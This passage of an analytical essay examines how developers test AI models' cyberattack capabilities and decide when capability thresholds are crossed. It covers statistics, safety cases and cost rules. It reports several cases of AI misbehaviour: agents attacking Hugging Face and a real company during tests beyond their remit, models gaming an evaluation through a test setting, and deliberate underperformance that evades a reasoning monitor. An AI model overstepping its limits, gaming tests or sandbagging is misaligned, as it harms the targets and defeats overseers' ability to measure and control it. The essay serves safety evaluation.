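### When the steps are not independent

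A model's attempts at the same step are rarely independent. Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark because it always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. If the 32 steps of an attack resemble random tasks from that benchmark, the model has about a 3% chance of being able to do them all, however many attempts it gets. A model that fails each task at random 10% of the time has the same score, but one retry per step raises its chance of completing the attack to 72%. Testers can tell the two apart by repeating the same tasks. Sol's score on SRE-Bench rose only from 55.9% with one attempt to 68.7% with four, which is closer to the first pattern than to the second.

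A single step that a model can't complete is enough to stop an attack. If a model always completes 31 steps of a 32-step attack and always fails the other, its average success rate per step is 97%, but it never finishes the attack. A model with a 97% chance of completing each step would finish more than a third of the time. Average scores across tasks don't distinguish these cases, so testers should also report where failed runs end.

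The results on The Last Ones suggest that some steps were much harder than others. If every step had been equally difficult for Mythos Preview, a 30% completion rate would imply about a 96% chance of success at each step, and the incomplete runs would have averaged about 12 steps. The seven incomplete runs averaged about 18. This would happen if the hardest steps were in the second half of the attack. But seven runs are too few to be sure, and the calculation assumes that a run ends at its first failure.

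Success at one step can also make later steps easier. Suppose a model finds an administrator's password early in half of its runs and then completes each step with 99% probability. In the other half, it doesn't find the password and completes each step with 81% probability. The average is still 90%, but the model completes about 36% of its attacks, while the formula gives 3%. The formula underestimates the danger because the successes occur together in the same runs.

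Alternative routes raise the chance further. An attacker with 20 independent routes, each with a 3.4% chance of success, would get through at least one about half the time. But real routes usually share steps. If all 20 depend on taking over the same well-protected server, the overall chance of success can't be higher than the chance of taking over that server. Zero Energy had no planned route, so nobody knew beforehand how many steps an attack would require or how many routes existed, and AISI could not have used this arithmetic to predict the result.

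Defenders make retries riskier. If a security team has a 2% chance of detecting and stopping the attack at each attempt, a model that makes 32 attempts goes undetected about 52% of the time. A model that makes 300 attempts, perhaps because it experiments more, goes undetected only 0.2% of the time, even though the two could have equal success rates on an unmonitored range. Evasion could therefore be the step that models fail in a real attack, and Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion from Sol to Astra.

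### How testers derive proxy tasks

A task score can help to predict attacks only if the task represents something that attackers need to do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind derived tasks from real cases. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. From these and other records of breaches, the researchers selected seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and denial of service (overwhelming a service so that users can't reach it). They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

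Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the bottlenecks in each of the seven attack chains by studying past breaches and asking experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage. A test built for a bottleneck can measure how much AI reduces the time, expertise or labour the stage requires. The researchers compare the seven chains to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, because they want to track how AI changes the cost of a typical selection of attacks.

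To see why the bottleneck matters, suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to develop an exploit and $1,000 to write deceptive emails. A model that cuts the cost of exploit development by 90% saves the attacker $54,000, while a model that gets full marks on a test of email writing can save at most $1,000 by writing the emails.

The resulting benchmark has 50 private challenges. In early 2025 an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including only one of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the method now matters more than the score.

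The method's main weakness is that the cases show only what attackers tried with the models they had. Many asked for information about known vulnerabilities or for help with malicious scripts. They could not yet have a model carry out an entire attack, so the records contain little evidence about what would limit an autonomous attacker. Help Net Security reports that the models had to devise experiments and build their own tools on Zero Energy, which may be a different kind of bottleneck.

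*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) adds that existing tests often neglect evasion and persistence (keeping long-term access to a compromised system). A benchmark that doesn't test these skills can't show whether a model is improving at them.

#### From a risk model to a test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning that should connect a proxy task to a claim about danger. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template covers the claim that a model is safe to release because it lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

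The argument begins with a risk model, which names a type of attacker, a harmful activity and a target. For example, an AI model might help someone without technical expertise match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer chooses the least demanding risk models, reasoning that an AI model that can't enable simple attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones. The developer then selects tasks that represent the activity, such as capture-the-flag exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, and tests the AI model on them by itself, with human oversight or as an assistant to people. The results support the safety claim if the AI model doesn't enable the attacker to match the next level of skill.

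Goemans and colleagues call the step from attack to task a substitution, because the developer replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about a set of exercises. The substitution works only if the exercises and test conditions are representative, and they require the developer to state this assumption and support it, for example with expert opinion or tests of people whose skill is known. They also want developers to list "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail.

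Claims of inability and claims of ability need different representativeness assumptions. A tester who infers inability from failure has to show that anyone capable of the attack could also do the task, while one who infers ability from success has to show that doing the task is enough for the attack. Sol solved most of SRE-Bench but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which undermines the second inference.

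A low score at exploiting software flaws does not show that a model is unable to carry out an intrusion. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet during Anthropic's misconfigured tests it used basic techniques to break into a real company and reach a production database. A safety case that relied only on exploit development would have missed this ability.

### The objection that scores do not measure risk

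*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that even a good measure of capability reveals little about harm. The two Cisco researchers divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A benchmark identifies a hazard and measures how reliably a model can perform the task, but it doesn't measure whether attackers will use the model or how much damage they will do.

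They expect attackers to adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise or helps them avoid defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and language models can write convincing emails cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks such attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing.

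Research by Cormac Herley suggests that some scammers deliberately send implausible messages, because only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's emails are may measure the wrong skill. This is a strong argument against choosing tasks without studying how attackers work, and Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis is one response to it.

The phishing figures are weaker evidence about capability thresholds. They cover about a year after ChatGPT's release, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology. Thresholds also concern rare and severe attacks, which would not show up in yearly totals of common crimes. A developer has to decide before release, when no adoption figures exist for the new model.

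The objection is mostly irrelevant to a threshold that describes an ability. If OpenAI wants to know whether a model can attack a hardened network from a single instruction, criminals' current preferences don't matter. The objection is much stronger against Google DeepMind's threshold, which refers to expected harm, and Meta's, which refers to catastrophic outcomes. A developer using either would need evidence about adoption and consequences as well as test scores.

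Events since the article appeared have weakened the case for its focus on adoption. The espionage campaign of September 2025 showed that a capable group was willing to build an operation around an AI model. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents attacked the company on their own during a test, so AI capability can lead to harm without any malicious person adopting it.

Even if a model can complete an attack on a range, a criminal using it would still face major obstacles. Mathur quotes AISI's view that an attacker would need to gain initial access, avoid or outpace any security team, and deal with the safeguards on public models. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend adding economic measures to evaluations, which would help estimate how many attackers could afford to try. AISI's cost figures for Zero Energy are a useful start, but they leave out the cost of obtaining an unsafeguarded model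 and preparing the attack.

### When a comparison fails

Even a well-chosen proxy task can't predict an attack if test conditions, such as the token budget, differ in ways that affect the result. AISI's February estimate of time horizons limited models to 2.5 million tokens, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, or 29 times as many. To compare isolated tasks with a cyber range, testers should plot success against tokens for both rather than rely on a single limit.

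Tools and access to information also affect the score. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts gave it web access and up to 64 subagents when it attacked a browser and an operating system. If one test finds an ability that the other misses, the set-up may be the reason. Astra scored 45.5% on Sandbox Bench, which provides source code, and 99.2% on SRE-Bench, which withholds it. These scores don't show that Astra works better without source code, because the tasks are different. To measure that effect, a tester would have to give the same model the same program with and without the source code.

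Models tested at different dates are hard to compare even if the test stays the same. Zero Energy's patches date from before September 2026. A model trained in 2027 might have learned about flaws disclosed after that date and could exploit them on the range even without internet access. Its advantage over GPT-6 Astra would then come partly from the range's outdated software. AISI could reduce this problem by installing current patches and testing both models again.

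Safeguards can make a model appear less capable than an older one that answers every question, unless testers adjust for refusals. On one biology test in OpenAI's system card, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%, which OpenAI uses as a cautious upper bound. Cybersecurity testers can make the same adjustment for short questions, but a refusal at the start of a long attack provides no evidence about the later steps, so they need to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

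Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 on Zero Energy. Those rates understate the improvement because Zero Energy was better defended. Neither result can be compared directly with an attack on a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

The same results can look very different depending on how success is defined. Astra solved nine of CyScenarioBench's ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. More attempts tend to raise the number of scenarios solved at least once but not the average success rate, so a model that gets more attempts can appear stronger.

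This measure can be unstable. Sol solved six scenarios and Astra solved nine, so Astra solved at least three that Sol did not. But Irregular reports that only one of Astra's nine was new for an OpenAI model, so earlier OpenAI models must have solved at least two of the scenarios that Sol failed. Part of the apparent progress from Sol to Astra therefore came from solving scenarios that OpenAI's models had solved before.

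## How much evidence should settle a threshold decision

Developers must base threshold decisions on tests that differ in their targets, budgets and definitions of success. OpenAI's decision on Astra is the best-documented example, because the company moved from doubt to a firm conclusion in 25 days and published some of its reasons.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal test results, and published no scores. Even so, it immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

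By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra met the threshold. It cited the perfect ExploitBench score, the test on newer V8 flaws, and its experts' tests on a browser and an operating system, but gave no rule for combining these results. The announcement doesn't specify which of the two Critical conditions Astra met, but all the evidence it cites concerns finding and exploiting flaws. The exploit condition requires zero-days, so ExploitBench should not have carried much weight, since all its flaws are known. The table compares the parts of that condition with the evidence in the announcement and the system card.

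| Part of the exploit condition | Strongest published evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Functional zero-day exploits | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Very little |
| All severity levels | Full control of an operating system | No breakdown by severity |
| Many systems | Successes on browsers, phones, databases and other software | Only two targets described as hardened |
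| Hardened | Official browser release, hardened operating system | Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets |
| Real-world critical systems | Widely used products | Laboratory copies, not working services |
| Without human intervention | Experts could not share ideas or steer the research | One request to move to the official browser release |

The best argument for treating two systems as "many" is that a model able to break products as different and well defended as a browser and an operating system can probably break many others. Astra's wider results support this. It solved at least nine Sandbox Bench challenges through zero-days, and OpenAI reports that Irregular's tests produced zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. One of these let anyone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in.

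However, OpenAI does not describe the Sandbox Bench software as hardened. The published evidence therefore covers zero-day exploits in many products, but in only two hardened ones.

Irregular's finding would be easier to weigh if readers knew how many fully hardened targets Astra attacked. If Astra attacked three and failed every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, while thirty straight failures would put the rate below about 10%. OpenAI's two successes still count as evidence, but Irregular's failed tests are a reason to doubt that Astra would succeed against most hardened targets.

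Little of the evidence published in early September addressed the attack condition. Astra had solved nine of the ten long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention this. Despite the router mistake and the old patches, AISI's Zero Energy results gave the attack condition much better support three months later. The Critical rating was therefore better supported in December than when OpenAI announced it. Not knowing which condition Astra met probably left no gap in its protection, because OpenAI designed the safeguards to prevent both exploit development and complete attacks.

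### Acting before the evidence is complete

OpenAI had already made a precautionary decision on weaker evidence in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It acknowledged in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. It had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an entire attack, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill (professional capture-the-flag exercises, its own cyber range and CVE-Bench) and set a score on each, which it called a canary threshold.

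If High capability requires all three skills, a model that fails any of the tests probably doesn't have it. A model that passes them all may still fall short, because the tests are easier than real attacks. OpenAI noted that its cyber range had no defenders and less clutter than a real network, and that CVE-Bench covers only web applications. It therefore described high scores on all three as "necessary but not sufficient". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability.

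The margin may have been very small. OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to be rated High. On CVE-Bench, which measures consistency, that model scored 87% and the new one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, which chance alone could easily produce. A precautionary rating is a sensible response to such a close result, but two nearly identical models can then receive different ratings.

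Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". This was a stronger claim than the system card made. A developer applies the same safeguards whether it treats a model as High or finds that it is High, but only the finding is evidence of what models can do. Anyone who later uses the date of the rating to measure progress needs to know whether the rating was based on such a finding.

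Google DeepMind builds the precaution into its tests. Version 2.0 of its framework described "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which signals that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. A third-party summary, ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. Google DeepMind could therefore announce that a model was close to the critical level without claiming that it had reached it, whereas OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex in the High category and applied that category's safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) also wrote that it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner.

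An alert is early enough only if it is set further below the critical level than models can progress between tests. Suppose a developer measures ability by time horizon and tests every three months. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by a factor of about 1.56 between tests, so the alert should be set at no more than 64% of the critical level. AISI's estimate three months earlier was a doubling time of eight months, which would have allowed an alert at 77%. A developer that relied on the older estimate could have had a model go from below the alert to above the critical level between two tests.

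Successive models can cross capability thresholds quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold for cyber capability but expected models to cross it "in the near future". It applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex less than three months later and rated Astra Critical less than seven months after that.

### Proving that an ability is present or absent

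It is much easier to prove that a model has crossed a threshold than that it hasn't, because one success proves the model has the ability, while failures only make the ability less likely. The exception is a threshold that requires the model to succeed often or against many targets. Even a series of successes then leaves some uncertainty, and how much depends on the number of runs.

In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and had the same chance of success, this result is reasonably compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (an exact 95% interval). A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in about 2.5% of 10-attempt tests, and a model with a rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times in about 2.5% of them. The table gives exact 95% intervals for other results.

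| Result | True success rates that fit it |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April: 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, May: 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy: 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's Elite challenges: 0 of 7 | 0% to 41% |

If the tester needs only an upper limit and accepts a 5% chance that it is too low, the 0 of 7 result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 35%. The table's limit is 41% because its interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The seven Elite challenges were different tasks, so the limit applies to the share of similar challenges that Astra could solve, not to its chance of solving any one of them.

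Showing that a success rate is very low takes many more runs. If a model fails *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. A tester would need 299 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1%. Those runs would cost about $128,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 per run on Zero Energy, and they would cover only one network.

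Runs are often not independent. If a broken tool or a poorly worded prompt makes one attempt fail, it will probably make the others fail too. This reduces the effective number of runs to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the actual number of runs and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, ten runs provide about as much information as two independent ones. Repeating the same test more times would then help little, and the tester would learn more by changing the scaffolding or the target.

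Nobody can list every attack that a future model might invent, so Goemans and colleagues separate conventional attacks from novel ones in their template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Developers can test for conventional attacks because past cases show what they require. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release and a written procedure for revising the safety case if monitoring reveals a new risk. Developers should therefore treat a finding that an ability is absent as provisional and specify what would reopen it.

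### What each mistake would cost

How certain a developer needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, in which the developer imposes safeguards on a model that hasn't crossed, and *M* the cost of a miss, in which it leaves them off a model that has. Imposing the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving them off has an expected cost of *pM*. The developer should therefore act when

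*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

In an invented example, a false alarm costs $200 million in lost sales and delayed defensive work, and a miss causes $5 billion in damage. The developer should act if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 200/5,200, or about 3.8%. At a probability of 10%, the expected cost is $180 million for acting and $500 million for waiting. At 2%, it is $196 million for acting and $100 million for waiting.

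The developer doesn't need a precise estimate of the damage. If there is a 10% chance that a model is Critical, the developer should act as long as a miss would cost more than $1.8 billion. OpenAI's framework concerns harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a small probability that a model is Critical could justify expensive safeguards.

The developer can also keep the safeguards on while it runs another test. Suppose that in the same example the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 10%, and a further test detects 90% of models that have crossed but wrongly flags 20% of those that haven't. A positive result raises the probability to 33%, so the developer keeps the safeguards. A negative result lowers it to 1.4%, so the developer removes them. The test reduces the expected cost of mistakes from $180 million to $86 million, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than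 $94 million. OpenAI followed this order in August, when it tightened its controls and then continued testing.

Under this rule, a developer also needn't take every precaution at the same time. If additional monitoring costs $10 million and would prevent the same $5 billion loss, it is worth adopting once the probability of that loss reaches 0.2%. A finding of "cannot rule out" is enough evidence for a cheap, reversible measure, but it may not be enough to cancel a release.

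The developer bears most of the losses from a false alarm, while the victims of an attack bear most of the harm from a miss. If the developer in the example counts only a tenth of the damage, it will wait to apply safeguards until the probability reaches 29%. At 10%, it would release the model without them, even though society as a whole would expect to lose much less if it applied them. This conflict of interest can affect a decision even if the developer estimates the probability honestly.

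### Thresholds defined by scores

Scores limit a developer's freedom to reinterpret the evidence. If the developer fixes the test, the conditions and the passing score in advance, it can't change the threshold after an inconvenient result, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is approaching them. It warns that words such as "meaningful" and "significant" may lead to thresholds that keep shifting as models improve. Under OpenAI's 2023 draft framework, a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed that number, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

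A model's score can change while its ability stays the same. Developers can lower a score by testing with a small budget or raise it by training on similar tasks. Models can also game a test. In a biology evaluation that OpenAI has since retired, some unfinished versions of its models used the name of a setting in the test environment to infer how many correct answers each question had.

Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem for a threshold decision. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so these results are not evidence that it underperformed in its cyber tests. However, a model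 that chose to underperform could stay below a numerical threshold.

Numerical tests also require human judgement. OpenAI set the passing scores for some of its biology tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls setting them difficult. It also has to decide how to combine several scores. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biological capability after it exceeded the preset score on three of the four tests. For GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber rating, OpenAI required a pass on all three tests. Applying that rule to the biology tests would have kept Astra below High.

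Supporters of scores can reply that private, regularly replaced tasks are harder to game, and that a model that hides its ability would undermine other tests too. These are good reasons to use scores to trigger precautions or further testing, but weaker reasons to define a threshold by a score. Each time a developer replaces the tasks, it has to choose a new passing score, which requires deciding what ability the score should represent.

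### Thresholds defined by demonstrated attacks

A demonstrated attack avoids much of the uncertainty about whether proxy tasks resemble real attacks. For example, Astra compromised the official release of a browser, so there was no need to infer from a simpler task that it could do so. Contamination and grading errors are also less of a concern. Such evidence is more likely to persuade sceptics, including managers who will lose revenue if the company delays a release.

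Requiring a demonstration makes the decision more certain but delays it. A model may have an ability for weeks before testers choose a target on which it succeeds. This delay matters because OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development. If OpenAI had required a demonstration in February, it would have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the High safeguards. The demonstration may also come from an accident. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

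Better testing can shorten the delay. Astra's attack on the official browser release took 41 hours in total, and a developer could run similar tests on versions of a model still in training. That would cut the delay from months to days, but only if the developer already suspected the model was dangerous enough to justify the expense, so it would still need cheaper tests to decide when to run the expensive ones.

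A threshold defined by impressive attacks can also miss common ones. Jackson and colleagues warn against focusing on rare events such as the complete takeover of a fully protected network. They describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. A test on hardened targets might not have revealed this danger. For thresholds that concern the help a model gives people, the equivalent of a demonstrated attack is a controlled trial with a comparison group.

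A demonstrated attack is good evidence that a model has crossed a threshold for autonomous attacks, provided the attack matches the threshold's wording. But requiring a demonstration before taking any precautions would be a milder version of the mistake of waiting until a live system is compromised.

### Expert judgement on combined evidence

A third approach, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as current best practice, is to consider the results of several evaluations and other sources together, because a single evaluation is unlikely to settle the matter. The Forum says its five warning signs, which range from planning attacks to attacking a hardened target, should also be considered together, since the abilities may reinforce each other. OpenAI's decision on Astra followed this approach.

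Combining evidence helps most when the tests have different weaknesses. Suppose, in another invented example, that there is a 10% probability before testing that a model has crossed the threshold, and that each of two positive results is five times as likely if it has crossed than if it hasn't. If the results are independent, the probability rises to 74%. If the second test only repeats what the first one measured, it rises to 36%. ExploitBench and the newer V8 set test the same software, so together they add less than two independent tests would. Zero Energy tests a different skill in a different setting, so a success there adds more than a second success on the same software.

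But the Forum offers no rule for combining the evidence, so a developer can reach the conclusion that suits it. It can emphasise Irregular's failures on hardened targets if it wants to release a model, or the browser exploit if it wants to advertise the model's power. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes the related criticism that that company's policy relies too much on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

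The choice of comparison can also hide progress. Jackson and colleagues point out that many frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with what people can do without AI. If each model is 30% more capable than the last, every step may look acceptable, but after five steps the model is 3.7 times as capable as the original.

Developers can limit this freedom without replacing judgement with a score. Before testing, they can write down which results would lead them to treat a model as having crossed the threshold, which would lead to more tests, and which would clear the model. If they then present the decision as a safety case, readers could identify the step they disagree with. OpenAI published something close to this for GPT-5.3-Codex, explaining why it tested three skills and why passing the tests was not enough. Its explanation of the more serious Astra rating is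 less complete because it doesn't connect the results to each part of the Critical definition.

Outside replication is the best protection against conflicts of interest and honest mistakes. For Astra, the maintainers who received OpenAI's reports could confirm the company's claims about the browser and the operating system without publishing details that would help attackers. An independent laboratory could then repeat the search with the same budget and count the failures.

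Outside testers also need adequate access. In September, AISI reported that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI was studying whether people could monitor the model, but missing summaries would also make it harder for an outside team to check how a model had solved a cyber task.

It seems best to make the final decision by weighing the evidence together under rules written in advance. Scores can trigger precautions earlier, and a confirmed attack that matches the threshold's definition can be enough to conclude that the threshold has been crossed. This approach still depends on the developer following its own rules, so outsiders need to see the rules before the results.

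### Probabilistic risk thresholds

Jackson and colleagues would replace yes-or-no thresholds with estimates of how likely a harmful outcome is. They propose Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain facts as nodes and the influence of one fact on another as links between them. Analysts can estimate each node's probabilities from tests, incident records and expert opinion, then update them when new evidence arrives. The threshold could be the highest probability of severe harm that society is prepared to accept.

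Suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts estimate a 30% probability that a model can carry out a certain attack. If it can, there is a 20% chance that a malicious group will gain unrestricted access to it within a year, and then a 10% chance that the group will cause severe harm. The annual risk is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%. If a successful test raises the first probability to 90%, the risk rises to 1.8% and exceeds an agreed limit of 1%. Safeguards that reduce the chance of access from 20% to 5% would lower it to 0.45%.

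This method makes the reasoning visible and lets analysts give some weight to weak evidence. It also connects test results to the attackers and defences that capability thresholds leave out. However, the numbers may be little better than guesses. Google DeepMind describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. Goemans and colleagues rejected quantitative risk thresholds in 2024 for a similar reason, arguing that they would imply a precision nobody could yet achieve. In the example above, analysts who put the chance of access at 2% instead of 20% would estimate a tenth of the risk, and little evidence exists to show which figure is right.

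Google DeepMind considers rough estimates useful for deciding which scenarios deserve the most attention. These estimates are less suitable as the only basis for a threshold, because a developer that dislikes the result can adjust the least certain number. A risk threshold would also make a model's rating depend on its safeguards, but a capability threshold is meant to determine which safeguards the model needs.

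Developers could adopt part of the proposal now by publishing the probability that a model has crossed a capability threshold. "Cannot rule out" could mean 2% or 60%, and the cost rule may require different measures for each. OpenAI could have published one figure on 7 August and another on 1 September. After several such decisions, outsiders could check whether about a fifth of the models given a 20% probability turned out to have crossed the threshold.
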